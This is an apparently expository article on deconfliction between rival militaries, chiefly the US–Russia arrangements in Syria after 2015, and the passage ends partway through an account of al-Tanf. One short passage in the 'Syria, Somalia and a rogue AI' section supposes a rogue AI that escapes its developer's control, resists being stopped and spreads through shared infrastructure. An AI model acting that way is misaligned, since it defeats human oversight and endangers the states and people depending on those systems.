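# Deconfliction between hostile militaries fighting a common enemy

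## What deconfliction means

Deconfliction is a military term for arrangements that keep separate forces from colliding with or firing on each other, with no shared plan or command. According to The Practical Guide to Humanitarian Law, soldiers first used the word for reducing the risk of friendly fire within one army or between allies. The Christian Science Monitor's *Feeling conflicted about deconfliction* quotes the Oxford English Dictionary, which defines the verb "deconflict" in terms of the flight paths of "one's own aircraft". The dictionary's first example comes from a 1975 issue of an aviation magazine. Aid agencies later borrowed the word for telling armies where their staff are, so that the armies don't shell them.

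Rival militaries also use deconfliction. Two forces that distrust each other may bomb the same town or patrol the same stretch of sea because they are fighting a common enemy. Each has good reason to hide its movements from the other, but needs the other to know enough about them to avoid hitting it by mistake.

### From keeping clear to fighting together

Suppose the air forces of two rival states, A and B, are both bombing an armed group that holds a town. Without an arrangement between them, A's pilots meet unknown jets in the dark and have seconds to guess what the other pilots intend.

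Under deconfliction, one military might fly above 6,000 metres and the other below 5,000, and an officer on each side can telephone the other. Neither side learns what the other plans to hit. One may consider the other's bombing criminal and continue to say so publicly.

Coordination begins when the two forces adjust their schedules, areas or tasks to one another while each keeps its own command. For example, A takes the northern half of the town because B has the southern half, or strikes at dawn because B strikes at dusk. OCHA, the UN office that organises humanitarian relief, lists information-sharing, task division and planning as the main elements of coordination between aid workers and soldiers. The line between coordination and deconfliction is blurry, since staying below 5,000 metres is already a kind of adjustment. Purpose is probably the best test. Height limits only keep aircraft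 apart, while dividing up the town makes the attack on the armed group more effective.

In joint operations, A and B share targets, intelligence or command to carry out one plan. For example, A's drones find a weapons store and B's bombers destroy it. The United States and Russia nearly did this in Syria in 2016. *Collision Avoidance* (Weiss and Ng, 2019), which draws on interviews with American officials, describes a plan for the two countries to share targeting data and coordinate airstrikes once a ceasefire had held for a full week. The ceasefire collapsed before the plan took effect.

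Deconfliction differs from both a ceasefire and an alliance. A ceasefire would stop the bombing of the town, while deconfliction lets it continue and may well make it easier. An alliance would oblige A to help B fight other enemies, but under deconfliction A and B can keep their aircraft apart over the town while arming opposite sides in the civil war around it, roughly as the United States and Russia did.

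Governments quarrel over these labels because those that imply closer contact look like approval of the other side. In October 2015 the Pentagon stopped calling its talks with Russia "deconfliction" and began calling them "basic technical discussions". The Christian Science Monitor suggested that this was because the dictionary definition of deconfliction includes coordinating aircraft, and Ash Carter, the US defence secretary, was insisting that he was not cooperating with Moscow. American law makes a similar distinction. Congress has barred military cooperation with Russia since the defence act for fiscal year 2015, and Weiss and Ng report that it later clarified that the ban does not limit talks meant to reduce "the risk of conflict". A coalition spokesman described this limited contact to Courthouse News by saying "we know where they are, and they know where we are".

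### Five things an arrangement can supply

1. Separation in space, height or time. A and B use different blocks of air or ground, or the same block at different altitudes or hours.
2. Recognition of who is who. Agreed signals and radio frequencies help a pilot or a ship's captain tell the rival from the enemy, and so does a list of places where each side has people.
3. Advance notice. A warns B before doing something that B might misread, such as firing missiles in an exercise or striking close to B's troops.
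4. A live contact. Somebody on each side can reach somebody on the other while an incident is under way. Usually this means a deconfliction line, a standing direct link between officers of two forces that operate in the same area, most often by telephone.
5. A way to review incidents. Afterwards the two sides compare accounts of what happened and change whatever practice caused it.

Militaries arrange separation and notice mostly before take-off, and rely mostly on recognition and live contact during flight. A draft glossary of flight terms from BSI (2024), the British standards body, similarly distinguishes "strategic deconfliction" before take-off, "tactical deconfliction" after it, and "collision avoidance", the last-resort swerve. An arrangement can have some of the five elements and lack others. Separation fails the first time an aircraft strays if there is no live contact, and duty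 officers who have a telephone line but no separation must sort out every crossing case by case.

Deconfliction measures also differ in how much they reveal. A height limit reveals almost nothing. A list of places to avoid reveals much more, because telling B where not to bomb also tells B where A's people are. Vladimir Putin ran into this problem in October 2015, when he complained that the Americans would neither give Russia targets they were certain were terrorists nor tell it which places to leave alone. Weiss and Ng quote the remark as an example of Russian sarcasm, but it also shows quite precisely how far the Americans were willing to go.

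### Why it asks for little trust

Suppose A's commanders believe that B lies about its aims and that those aims are vile. If their aircraft collide, A still loses a pilot and may be drawn into a war it does not want. B faces the same risks. To deconflict, A therefore has to believe only that B also wants to avoid collisions, and it can check on its own radar whether B is keeping to its altitude layer.

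Weiss and Ng reach a similar conclusion about Syria, where limited arrangements were possible because they "required relatively little trust or political capital". Carter said publicly that his Russian counterpart had misled him about the purpose of Russia's intervention, but his department still signed a flight-safety document with the Russian ministry. General Joseph Dunford, then the most senior American officer, said the Russians were "as enthusiastic as we are" about deconfliction, in remarks that Small Wars Journal carried. But chronic distrust between the two countries' intelligence services helped prevent them from sharing intelligence.

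The political scientist Arthur Stein had already made the argument in general terms. *Coordination and collaboration* (Stein 1982) distinguishes two problems that states face when each acts alone. In a dilemma of common aversions, both want to avoid a particular outcome, though they may disagree about which alternative is best. In a dilemma of common interests, both would gain from a bargain that each is tempted to break. The table illustrates the first problem with invented payoffs, listing A's first in each cell. Both air forces would prefer the upper layer.

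| | B flies low | B flies high |
|---|---|---|
| A flies high | 2, 1 | −10, −10 |
| A flies low | −10, −10 | 1, 2 |

Once A has the upper layer and B the lower, B may grumble, but if it climbs on its own it drops from 1 to −10. No inspector has to stop it. Stein calls an arrangement self-enforcing only in this strict sense, where the cheat's own act brings the cost at once and nobody has to retaliate. Dilemmas of common interests have no such protection. Pooling intelligence looks like one of them, since each side does best by taking the other's secrets and handing over few of its own, and bargains of that kind need monitoring and some way to secure compliance. (Stein's word for the lighter remedy is "coordination", which in his usage takes in a good deal of what is deconfliction here.)

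### When one side profits from danger

All of this assumes that both sides want less risk. Now suppose each air force can either hold its course or give way, and that if only one holds its course, it gets the airspace.

| | B gives way | B holds course |
|---|---|---|
| A gives way | 0, 0 | −2, 5 |
| A holds course | 5, −2 | −10, −10 |

This is the game of chicken. A collision is still the worst result for both, but A does better by holding course if it thinks B will probably turn. If *p* is the chance that B gives way, holding course is worth 5*p* − 10(1 − *p*) to A and giving way is worth −2(1 − *p*), so holding course is better when *p* is above 8/13, or about 62%. A therefore benefits from looking reckless, because fear makes B more likely to turn. An agreement that makes flights predictable removes that advantage. Stein notes that in chicken the compromise in which both give way does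 not enforce itself, and that each side needs assurance that the other will stick to it.

Weiss and Ng think Russia's dangerous manoeuvres over Syria, like those over the Baltic and the Black Sea, often had narrow aims, such as forcing the Americans to talk on the deconfliction line or to change an arrangement in Russia's favour. A coalition spokesman admitted that pilots were struggling to tell baiting from honest mistakes. Russian statements could be ambiguous too. Shortly before the Russian strikes began, Foreign Minister Sergei Lavrov warned of "unintended incidents" if the two militaries did not cooperate, as Defense One (2015) reported. His warning was sensible safety advice, but it was also a way to get Washington to negotiate.

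This limit is real but partial. A state that exploits the risk of a crash seldom wants one to happen, so it has reason to keep the hotline open even while its pilots fly too close to the other side's aircraft.

### The Incidents at Sea agreement

The main forerunner of these arrangements grew out of such a contest. In the late 1960s, American and Soviet ships were bumping one another and aircraft were making threatening passes, according to the Federation of American Scientists. Washington proposed talks in 1968, Moscow accepted in 1970, and the two governments signed the Incidents at Sea agreement in May 1972. Smith, in *Incidents‐At‐Sea Treaty, U.S.–Soviet*, attributes the quick negotiation, two sessions of nine days, to naval staffs discussing practical matters away from political attention. Each navy agreed to stay clear of the other's formations, keep its shadowing ships at a safe distance,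 and use recognised signals when manoeuvring nearby. The agreement also banned mock attacks and shining lights on the bridges of the other side's ships. Each side was generally to give three to five days' notice of anything dangerous to ships or aircraft, and to report incidents through the naval attachés in the two capitals. Raynova (2016), in *Avoiding and Managing Hazardous Incidents in the Euro-Atlantic Area*, sorts the terms into restraint, communication, incident response and monitoring, which are close to the five functions above. The terms on separation were vague. The Soviets wanted fixed minimum distances but the US Navy refused, and Moss, writing for the U.S. Naval Institute, found the dispute still open 45 years later.

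The American and Soviet navies met every year to review the past year's incidents, taking turns as host. Before the first review, in Washington in 1973, Vice Admiral J.P. Weinel told the American delegation not to posture or fish for secrets, and to accept that the Russians might be right. He said both sides could see the foolishness of "the games of chicken". *Trust Began with a Lie* (Winkler 2016) also describes what happened when the Soviet delegation's luggage failed to arrive. Weinel falsely told Admiral Vladimir Alekseyev that the Americans had not finished searching it, and Alekseyev went around Washington praising Weinel's honesty. Apparently Alekseyev was willing to work with the Americans even though he believed they were searching his luggage.

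The reviews also changed how both sides behaved. Navy Secretary John Lehman said in 1983 that when the Americans raised a pattern of Soviet harassment, "those practices stopped", and that after Soviet complaints the US Navy had changed how its fighters joined up on Soviet bombers. *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations* (Winkler, 2022) describes how the Pentagon nearly postponed the May 1980 review after the invasion of Afghanistan and a run of incidents around an American ship in the Barents Sea. A legal adviser argued that the review was the right place to seek redress. The delegation flew to Moscow but declined the lavish outings.

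Bogart's review of Winkler's book, *Incidents at Sea*, mentions over 300 reportable incidents since 1972 with the Soviet or Russian and Chinese navies. A reviewer for Air University, the US Air Force's college, objects that Winkler uses virtually no Russian sources, so the explanation of why the Soviets complied rests mostly on American recollections. One American delegate thought the Soviet navy valued the agreement because it set the navy apart from the other Soviet services as the one that dealt directly with the US Navy. If so, prestige explains part of the compliance that the low-trust argument attributes to fear of accidents. The meetings continued, with breaks of several years, and *U.S., Russia meet to discuss intercepts at air and sea* (Mccurdy, 2021) reported one in Moscow in May 2021.

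In 1989 the two governments added an *Agreement on the Prevention of Dangerous Military Activities*, which extended beyond the sea to cover ground forces, lasers and interference in "command and control networks". According to Raynova's summary, a side that detects harmful interference may notify the other, and if the other finds that its own activities are the cause, it must quickly stop them.

### Syria, Somalia and a rogue AI

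The fullest record of deconfliction between rivals comes from two later cases. In September 2015 Russia began bombing in Syria to support President Bashar al-Assad. A US-led coalition had already been striking the Islamic State there for more than a year. Defense One's *U.S., Russia Discussing Deconfliction in Syria* (2015) reports that the US and Russian militaries discussed deconfliction a day after the first Russian strikes. On 20 October they signed a memorandum on flight safety. The Department of Defense's *Statement from Pentagon Press Secretary Peter Cook on Memorandum of Understanding* stressed that the memorandum included no sharing of intelligence or targets.

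From 2008, many countries, some of them rivals, sent warships to the waters off Somalia to stop pirates from seizing merchant ships. Their officers met in Bahrain in a voluntary forum called Shared Awareness and Deconfliction (SHADE), whose rules discourage negative comments about any nation's activities.

The third case, a rogue AI, is hypothetical. A rogue AI is an AI system that acts outside the control of its developer and every government, and resists being stopped. It could spread through the internet, cloud services and software that hostile states all depend on, and each state might try to contain it on machines the others also use.

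In Syria and off Somalia, the main parties were rivals but not at war with each other. The Incidents at Sea agreement was also between two navies at peace. States at open war are trying to hit each other, so the argument that both sides want to avoid a clash cannot simply carry over to them.

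## The 2015 US–Russia memorandum and the Syria deconfliction line

American commanders had less than two hours' notice before Russian aircraft began bombing in Syria on 30 September 2015, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Russian Roulette* (2015). The US-led coalition had been striking Islamic State there for a year. At about the same time, by Weiss and Ng's account, a Russian three-star general walked into the US defence attaché's offices in Baghdad and demanded that American air missions over Syria stop, but the Americans kept flying.

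Russia had sent about 40 aircraft. Four were Su-30SM fighters, built to fight other aircraft and of little use against an enemy without an air force, so the coalition had to watch them closely. Over the next two weeks, Russian and coalition aircraft several times came within 10 to 20 miles of each other. According to unconfirmed press reports, which the Pentagon did not deny, some came as close as 500 feet. Russian pilots also left their patrol patterns to inspect coalition drones. A week into the campaign, Russian warships in the Caspian Sea fired 26 cruise missiles over Iran and Iraq at targets in Syria, and airlines rerouted flights to avoid their path.

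The extent of the danger is debatable. Colonel Steve Warren, the coalition's spokesman, called it dangerous for two sets of aircraft to share airspace without clear rules. But he also said that coalition crews had not been at risk, because they could see nearly everything in the sky, and that only one aircraft had changed its bombing run because of Russian aircraft nearby. The two air forces also operated mostly in different areas. Russia's first strikes fell largely around Homs and Aleppo, where Assad's troops were struggling against other rebels, while Islamic State was strongest further east.

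Washington had broken off military talks with Moscow after Russia seized Crimea in 2014, and Russia asked for new ones, according to Babb and Hannas's *Assad, Putin Discuss Syria in Moscow; Russia-US Flight MOU; Kerry-Lavrov Meeting Friday* (2015). Lieutenant General Robert Otto, the US Air Force's intelligence chief, said he wanted something between a last-minute warning from the Russians and a full exchange of daily flight orders. The negotiators met by secure video conference and held their third round on 14 October, according to DW's *US, Russia near Syria air safety deal* (2015). The two defence ministries signed the memorandum six days later.

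### What the two ministries signed

The text of the 2015 memorandum is secret at Moscow's request. Outsiders know about it from official descriptions, chiefly those given by the Pentagon's press secretary, Peter Cook, and in a Russian defence ministry press release.

By Cook's account in the Department of Defense statement, aircrews were to show "professional airmanship at all times" and use specific radio frequencies. The two militaries would set up a communication line on the ground, and a working group would deal with any problems in carrying out the rules. Cook told reporters that crews would not need to talk to each other if both sides followed the protocols, as Inside Defense reported in *US, Russia Sign Syrian Airspace Agreement*. If they did need to talk, they could use a radio frequency, with the ground line as a backup.

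The memorandum also required aircraft to keep a "safe distance". Cook would not give the figure but said that American crews knew exactly what it was. However, GantNews reported that an official with direct knowledge of the agreement said it specified no distance in feet or miles. Both could be right if American commanders gave their own crews a figure that the Russians never agreed to. Cook's public test was whether an approach "could be deemed as threatening or hostile", which leaves much to the judgment of the pilot being approached. The US Navy had also refused fixed distances in the Incidents at Sea agreement, so the vagueness may have suited the Americans as much as the Russians.

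The rules covered drones as well as manned aircraft, and applied only over Syria. The Russian ministry said Washington had promised to pass them on to its coalition partners, according to The Washington Times (2015). Air & Space Forces Magazine noted that Washington wanted no similar deal with Iran or Syria. The coalition therefore had a line to only one of the three governments whose forces it might run into, and had to hope the Russians would speak for the other two. Jim Mattis, Carter's successor as defence secretary, confirmed in 2017 that the Americans had no such contact with Damascus.

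Nobody announced a penalty for breaking the rules. When asked what would happen if Russia broke them, Cook said the United States would "raise concerns" and "take it from there", according to the Washington Examiner's *Russia, U.S. reach agreement on Syrian airspace*. American crews kept the right to defend themselves.

The memorandum deliberately excluded zones of cooperation, intelligence sharing and any exchange of target information. Otto had said that he had little trust in the Russians and could not picture giving them his intelligence. The Russians presented the memorandum as a beginning. Anatoly Antonov, the deputy defence minister, said that it showed "a big potential for cooperation", including against terrorism, according to DW's *US and Russia sign 'memo' on Syrian airspace* (2015). Cook replied that it implied no support for Russian policy. The two governments could keep their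 aircraft apart without settling that disagreement. The joint targeting plan they discussed in 2016 never took effect.

### A call between Qatar and Khmeimim

The American end of the deconfliction line was in the Combined Air Operations Center at Al Udeid air base in Qatar, from which the coalition ran its flights over Syria. The Russian end was at Khmeimim, Russia's main air base in Syria, near the Mediterranean coast. The Washington Times (2017) described the phone in Qatar as an ordinary black plastic 1990s-era telephone. *As Syria War Tightens, US-Russian Military Hotlines Hum*, a Reuters report carried by Voice of America, describes an August 2017 visit to the hotline station, where two linguists, both native Russian speakers, handled the conversations with Russian commanders.

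Each side typically called when it was planning something the other might run into. Some calls were scheduled and others were made as needed. Major General David Nahom, a senior officer at Al Udeid, gave an example of an unscheduled call, in which the Russians would say they were going to strike a particular place and ask whether the coalition had friendly forces on the ground there. The Americans then had to work out where their own people and their Syrian partners were. If any were there, the strike became a point of dispute. Lieutenant General Jeffrey Harrigian, who commanded American air forces in the region, said the process "often takes several phone calls", according to *US Increases Contacts With Russia to Avoid Conflict Over Syria* (Sisk, 2017).

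When the Americans were planning an operation, they told the Russians where it would take place, but "we don't give them specifics", Harrigian said. He did not define specifics, but given what the memorandum left out, they presumably included the target and the intelligence behind it. Weiss and Ng describe the principle as giving the Russians just enough information to keep their personnel out of the wrong place at the wrong time. A Russian officer who knew that coalition jets would be over a certain valley that night could keep his own aircraft away without learning the target.

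The Russians used the line in the same way. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Russia Notifies US of Strikes* reported that they gave warning on 8 December 2015 before bombers and cruise missiles attacked targets in Syria. Cook said that they had done so "a handful of times" by then, usually when firing cruise missiles. In August 2016 Russian bombers flew from an Iranian base across Iraq to Syria. Russia gave notice over the line, and the American air centre ensured the bombers' safe passage, according to the magazine's *Russia Gets Safe Passage for ISIS Strikes*. The memorandum did not apply to Iraq, so by then the officers were using the line for more than their governments had agreed to.

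On 17 October 2016, a Russian fighter and an American aircraft unintentionally passed within half a mile of each other. The crews spoke by radio at once, and their headquarters followed up on the deconfliction line. Pentagon officials later went over the flight rules with the Russians by video, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Keeping the Line Open*. Such reviews had been going on for some time. The Department of Defense's *Statement by Pentagon Press Secretary Peter Cook on US-Russia Video Conference* (2016) describes one in May 2016 at which civilian and military officials discussed how well each side was keeping to the memorandum.

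The number of calls rose as Islamic State lost ground and the forces fighting it crowded together. American officials told Reuters in August 2017 that there were about 10 to 12 a day. By October, Nahom put the number at 15 to 20. He called the work "very trying at times", because the two countries wanted different things from the war.

### Channels above the duty officers

By late 2017 American and Russian officers could reach each other at five levels.

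| American end | Russian end | Matters they handled |
|---|---|---|
| Air operations centre, Qatar | Khmeimim air base | Daily flights and strikes |
| Ground cell, Kuwait, from summer 2017 | Khmeimim air base | Positions of troops and partner forces |
| Commander of the coalition task force | Commander of Russian forces in Syria | Threats and disputed areas |
| Director for strategic plans, Joint Staff (three stars) | Counterpart on the General Staff | Disputes needing a decision in the capitals |
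| Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | Chief of the General Staff | Crises |

The Obama administration meant to limit contact with the Russian defence ministry to mid-level officials, and it did so until November 2015, when Turkey, a NATO member, shot down a Russian bomber near the Syrian border. General Dunford then contacted his Russian counterpart, General Valery Gerasimov, and told him that the United States would do whatever it had to do to defend itself. Weiss and Ng credit this with deterring rash Russian moves against coalition aircraft in the following weeks.

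The two men could not meet in person until the Trump administration relaxed the limits on high-level contact imposed after the annexation of Crimea. They met in Azerbaijan in February 2017, in Turkey a month later, and in Helsinki in June 2018 (Garamone 2018). They agreed to keep the substance of their talks private, which Dunford said was to avoid "politicization", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine.

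Lower-ranking officers staffed the original telephone line at first, but by May 2017 generals were using it, according to RFE/RL. By 2017 the calls were increasingly about giving up territory or stopping an advance. A duty officer can say where aircraft will be, but cannot make those commitments.

### The ground cell

The army's part of the system began with a Russian threat. In the Stanley Center's *The Weirdest War* (2022), Robert Hamilton, the American colonel who became the first head of the ground cell, describes a night-time call in 2017 between Colonel General Vladimir Zarudnitsky, the Russian commander in Syria, and Lieutenant General Stephen Townsend, who led the coalition. Zarudnitsky said that American troops had 48 hours to leave their small base at al-Tanf, in the south-eastern desert, or Russian forces would attack them. Townsend asked, "Are we going to talk or are we going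 to fight?" He said that if the answer was fight, he would end the conversation and tell al-Tanf to prepare. Zarudnitsky said that he preferred to talk, and the Americans stayed.

The interpreter for this exchange was a young airman who happened to be on night duty in Qatar and spoke with Townsend by telephone. Townsend decided he needed his own team. With an interpreter in the room, he could mute the phone and ask what the Russian had really meant, and he and the interpreter could read each other's faces.

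He also thought that keeping ground forces apart was a different job from keeping aircraft apart. Jets move faster, but both militaries had good radar coverage of most of Syria, and only a few air forces flew there. Nobody knew where all the ground forces were. These included the American, Russian and Syrian armies, Hezbollah, various Shia militias, Turkish-backed groups, jihadists, and the Syrian Democratic Forces (SDF), a Kurdish and Arab force that the Americans trained and advised. Smaller groups changed sides with little warning.

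Hamilton ran the cell from August to October 2017 and describes its workings in *Russian and American De-Confliction Efforts in Syria* (Hamilton, 2018). He and four interpreters worked at the coalition's headquarters in Kuwait, with a dedicated telephone line and a separate email channel to Khmeimim. The cell and its Russian counterpart exchanged routine messages, and generals on the two sides occasionally spoke. Proto Thema's *How one phone line keeps US & Russia from fighting in Syria* (2017) describes a visit later that year to a small room with two workstations and a phone labelled "Russia phone". A senior officer would start the call, and the team would put it on the loudspeaker and translate. There were up to a dozen calls on busy days. The Russians had only recently added English speakers of their own.

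Part of Hamilton's job was to explain the Russians to American generals, who were baffled that Russia assured them of partnership against Islamic State while threatening to bomb the SDF. He had met the same problem in Geneva in 2016, where he and other Americans monitored a ceasefire alongside Russian officers. When a colleague there asked why the Russians lied to them every day, Hamilton replied that the Americans wanted the war to end, while the Russians wanted to win it. He still went on to run a cell whose purpose was to talk to the Russians.

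### The Euphrates and the circle at al-Tanf

Armies cannot pass over one another at different heights, so American and Russian commanders separated them on the map. They had begun doing this case by case in 2016, reportedly at a Russian official's suggestion, and in the summer of 2017 they made a series of agreements about it. The dividing line ran from a point south-west of the town of Tabqa east to the Euphrates, and then followed the river towards the city of Deir ez-Zor, as Voice of America described it. Russia and the Syrian army would stay west of the river and the Americans and the SDF east of it. (American officers called this boundary the "deconfliction line" too, the same name as the telephone.)

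From the start, the Americans kept Tabqa and al-Tanf as exceptions, both on the western side. The two militaries agreed on a 55-kilometre perimeter around al-Tanf. By Weiss and Ng's account, the Russians promised to respect American control inside it, and the Americans promised not to support attacks on the Syrian government by the opposition groups based there. A circle suited a lone desert outpost with no river to mark a boundary. The American promise was needed because Assad's enemies could otherwise have used the area as a shelter, and some still did.

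Russia challenged the river boundary within weeks. In August 2017 the Syrian army, with Russian support, set out to relieve Deir ez-Zor, where Islamic State had besieged two government garrisons since 2014. Zarudnitsky's successor, Colonel General Sergei Surovikin, told Townsend that the operation required a "zone of exclusive operations" on the American side of the river, 30 kilometres deep and 130 wide. Townsend acknowledged the operation but ignored the request. In September the Russians demanded a larger zone that extended to the Iraqi border.

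The Americans refused because the SDF was about to advance down that bank, and because they doubted that the Russians would fight Islamic State there. Hamilton writes that the Russians and the Syrian army habitually made deals that let Islamic State fighters leave, some of whom the Americans then had to fight elsewhere. The dispute that followed looks like Stein's dilemma of common aversions, since both sides wanted a boundary but the Russians wanted it further east.

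After Russian strikes wounded SDF fighters despite American calls, the United States and Russia sent small delegations to the Jordanian army's headquarters in Amman. The night before the meeting, Russian and Syrian troops crossed the Euphrates just south of Deir ez-Zor so that any new line would have to take account of them. The agreement let them stay but confined them to a few square kilometres on the eastern bank, a counterpart to the American exceptions in the west.

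At a second round in Amman in early October, the delegations extended the river boundary to the Iraqi border. The Americans wanted to fly west of the river around al-Mayadin, where they believed Islamic State's leaders were, and the Russians wanted to fly east of it to protect Deir ez-Zor. They agreed that either side's aircraft could cross if the flight was cleared with the other side first. The Russians asked the American linguists to translate the agreement, which took until late at night. The Russians arrived hungover the next morning and barely looked at the Russian text before approving it.

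Washington and Moscow were slower to approve the draft. Government lawyers in Washington objected to a few words, and the Russians at Khmeimim never mentioned it again while Hamilton was there. Neither capital had approved it by the time the two armies reached the Iraqi border, but Hamilton writes that both sides generally respected it anyway. In November, American and Russian officers agreed on the extended boundary and on advance notice before anyone crossed the river, though the coalition was soon complaining that aircraft were flying across despite the agreement.

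If armies mostly obey an unapproved draft, that is good evidence that such an arrangement can rest on interest alone, without a binding text. But American threats, as well as fear of accidents, held the Euphrates line in place. Brett McGurk, the US envoy to the coalition, later recalled telling the Russians, "If you cross that river, we'll kill you." A height limit is self-enforcing in Stein's sense because a jet that strays to the wrong height endangers itself at once. A militia wading a river at night runs no such risk, so on the ground the Americans had to be willing to shoot.

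### Working within the law

American officers deconflicted operations with Russia under a ban on military cooperation that Congress renewed every year. Dunford said in February 2017 that the ban would last until Russia ended its occupation of Ukrainian territory, and that it allowed him to do little more than keep operations apart and set up a communication line for crises.

According to Hamilton, the Americans used the word "de-confliction" because the law ruled out cooperating or coordinating with Russia in Syria. The ban also favoured informing the Russians rather than making agreements with them. An officer who told Khmeimim that coalition aircraft would be in an area that night had made no joint plan. In his reply to Surovikin, Townsend took note of a Russian operation without accepting any part of it. The Americans wanted to withhold details for their own security, and doing so also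 helped them comply with the law.

The dividing lines are harder to reconcile with that reading. During the dispute over Deir ez-Zor, the American side proposed that Russia keep attacking Islamic State west of the Euphrates while American forces destroyed it to the east. The cell told Khmeimim that the SDF's advance would complement the Russian one. Dividing a province so that each army clears its own half is hard to distinguish from coordination. The officers argued that the line was meant to stop the two armies from shooting at each other, and that its usefulness against Islamic State was a by-product. Congress came to a similar view in the act for fiscal year 2019, which clarified that the ban allowed such talks.

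Weiss and Ng think that the Trump administration could have tried to get Congress to loosen the restrictions further, but that the Pentagon had no interest in doing so. Carter and other officials had opposed joint operations with Russia for reasons besides the law, including the civilian casualties caused by Russian bombing. The law gave them grounds to refuse whenever Moscow asked for more cooperation.

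### What the line achieved

The deconfliction line's clearest successes came when the United States attacked Russia's ally, Syria. In April 2017, after a chemical attack on Syrian civilians, American destroyers fired Tomahawk cruise missiles at a Syrian air base where Russians were stationed. Sisk reported that the Americans warned Russia in time for it to move its people out. Moscow could have passed the warning on to Damascus, but Washington evidently preferred that risk to killing Russian soldiers. A year later, after another chemical attack, the United States, Britain and France struck Syrian chemical weapons sites despite Russian warnings. Weiss and Ng report that the Americans again used the line to manage the danger.

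Russia responded to the first of these strikes by announcing that it was leaving the line. The Pentagon had praised the line for a year and a half, but now stopped saying whether it was still in use, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *US No Longer Talking About Deconfliction Communications with Russia*. A coalition spokesman said that publicly discussing the line's daily operation had not been productive. By late May, Harrigian was saying that contacts had increased. In June an American fighter shot down a Syrian jet that was attacking near the SDF. Moscow suspended the memorandum again and warned that it would treat coalition aircraft west of the Euphrates as targets. The Americans kept flying there and talking to the Russians. The 10 to 12 calls a day that Reuters reported took place two months later.

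Weiss and Ng conclude that the line "has never actually been shut down". Nearly all the evidence for this comes from American officials, and Proto Thema reported in December 2017 that it was unclear whether Moscow had ever carried out its threats to cut the line. Still, it makes sense that Moscow would announce suspensions without carrying them out. Announcing a suspension showed Assad and the Russian public that Moscow was angry, while cutting the line would have put Russian pilots in more danger when American commanders were most nervous. Because both militaries kept quiet about their calls, nobody could easily show that the line had stayed open.

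The line also stayed open in February 2018, when a force that included Russian mercenaries attacked an SDF position with American advisers in it. Harrigian said in U.S. Central Command's *Department Of Defense Press Briefing by Lieutenant General Harrigian* (2018) that the coalition had watched fighters gather for a week and had used the line to remind the Russians who was at the position. It called them again as the attack began. The calls did not stop the attack, but American and Russian regular forces did not fight each other that night.

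It is harder to establish whether the memorandum prevented a collision, because the evidence is that none happened. In December 2015, seven weeks after the signing, Cook said that it had "achieved its stated purpose". Hamilton credits the deconfliction effort as a whole with preventing accidental escalation up to 2018, though he had run part of it. But Warren claimed that crews were safe before there were any rules, and the two air forces began the war in different parts of the country. The case for the memorandum is stronger in the second half of 2017, when the air forces were crowding into what Nahom called "the same small piece of sky", their partners on the ground were sometimes shooting at each other, and officers were on the telephone all day.

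### After the Islamic State campaign

The hotline stayed open after the campaign that had kept it busy was over. Coalition and Russian officers set up further flight protocols in 2019, and the two sides stayed in contact after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. In spring 2023, U.S. Air Forces Central still cited the hotline and the zone around al-Tanf as rules in force when it complained about Russian flights. Armed Russian fighters had flown over coalition positions 26 times between 1 March and 19 April, contrary to the 2019 protocols. Lieutenant General Alexus Grynkewich, the American air commander, said that he had not seen "this kind of disregard" for agreed rules in his career. He linked this conduct to the recent loss of an American drone over the Black Sea after Russian jets intercepted it.

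Russia's air campaign lost its purpose when Assad's government fell in December 2024. The American withdrawal from Syria removed the other military that the 2015 memorandum covered. It is unclear whether either government ever formally ended the memorandum.

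## Where the Syria arrangements failed

The telephone line between Qatar and Khmeimim was working during the worst incidents between American and Russian-backed forces in Syria. The failures came from the officers using it and from fighters whom neither side controlled. Sometimes an officer gave a wrong location or insisted on speaking to a particular colleague. At other times Russian officers heard a clear warning and did nothing, or replied that the fighters weren't theirs.

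### Twenty-seven minutes near Deir ez-Zor

On 17 September 2016 coalition aircraft mistakenly bombed Syrian soldiers near Deir ez-Zor. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Mistaken Targeting, Communication Delays Caused Strike on Syrian Forces* reported that surveillance aircraft had begun following a vehicle two days earlier, and that analysts wrongly identified it as Islamic State's. When it drove into a camp and the men there treated it with deference, the analysts decided the whole camp belonged to Islamic State. The men wore no recognisable uniforms. One analyst, who had seen a tank on the video, typed into a chat room that the force "can't possibly be ISIL", according to Air Force Times' *Investigation* (2016). Nobody passed this on to the officers who approved the strike.

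The coalition did call the Russians beforehand. Brigadier General Richard Coe, who led the American investigation, said it had never before used the line to warn them of a strike. It did so this time because it was sending many aircraft to an area it hardly knew. But the American caller said the target was nine kilometres south of the airfield, when it was nine kilometres south of the city (Pawlyk, 2016, *Human Error Blamed in Deadly US Strike on Syrian Troops*). Press accounts put the error at between three and nine kilometres. Coe thought the Russians might have objected if they had heard the right location, according to The Hill's *US military blames September strike against Syrian forces on human error*.

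After the bombing started, a Russian officer called the base in Qatar to say that the coalition was hitting Syrian troops. An American colonel answered, but the Russian would not give him the message and asked for his usual contact, who was on the other side of the base. According to The Hill, the Russians hung up, called again and waited on the line. The investigation found that the message took 27 minutes to get through, and that 15 of the 37 strikes fell in that time. The aircraft then stopped bombing immediately.

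Weiss and Ng write that the Americans stopped their attack immediately when the Russians objected, but that is true only if counted from the end of the 27 minutes. The investigation's figures also imply that 22 strikes had fallen before the Russians first called. This is hard to reconcile with Air & Space Forces Magazine's report that the Russians called as soon as the bombing began, but it fits President Assad's claim that the attack lasted nearly an hour.

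Investigators working from overhead video could confirm only 15 deaths but believed the real number was higher. The Syrian Observatory for Human Rights, a monitoring group, reported more than 80. The Russian defence ministry said that over 60 soldiers had died and about 100 were wounded. Assad called the attack deliberate and said that Islamic State had assaulted the same position immediately afterwards. Russian officials took no part in the American investigation, so nobody has published a Russian account of the 27 minutes.

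Coe said that the coalition, not Russia, was responsible for choosing targets correctly, but that the strikes would have continued without the Russian call. The hotline therefore saved lives that day, though it would have saved more if the Russian officer had been willing to talk to someone he did not know. Coe recommended that officers give urgent safety information to whoever answers. Pellerin reported in *U.S. Air Forces Central Command Completes Dayr Az Zawr Investigation* that the coalition had already changed how it used the hotline.

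### Two strikes on al-Tanf

Three months earlier, the Americans had been the ones asking for a halt, when Russian aircraft dropped cluster bombs on the desert garrison at al-Tanf on 16 June 2016. The garrison belonged to the New Syrian Army, a rebel unit that the Americans had trained to fight Islamic State and to stay away from Assad's forces. No American advisers were there, and about 20 British special forces troops had left the day before.

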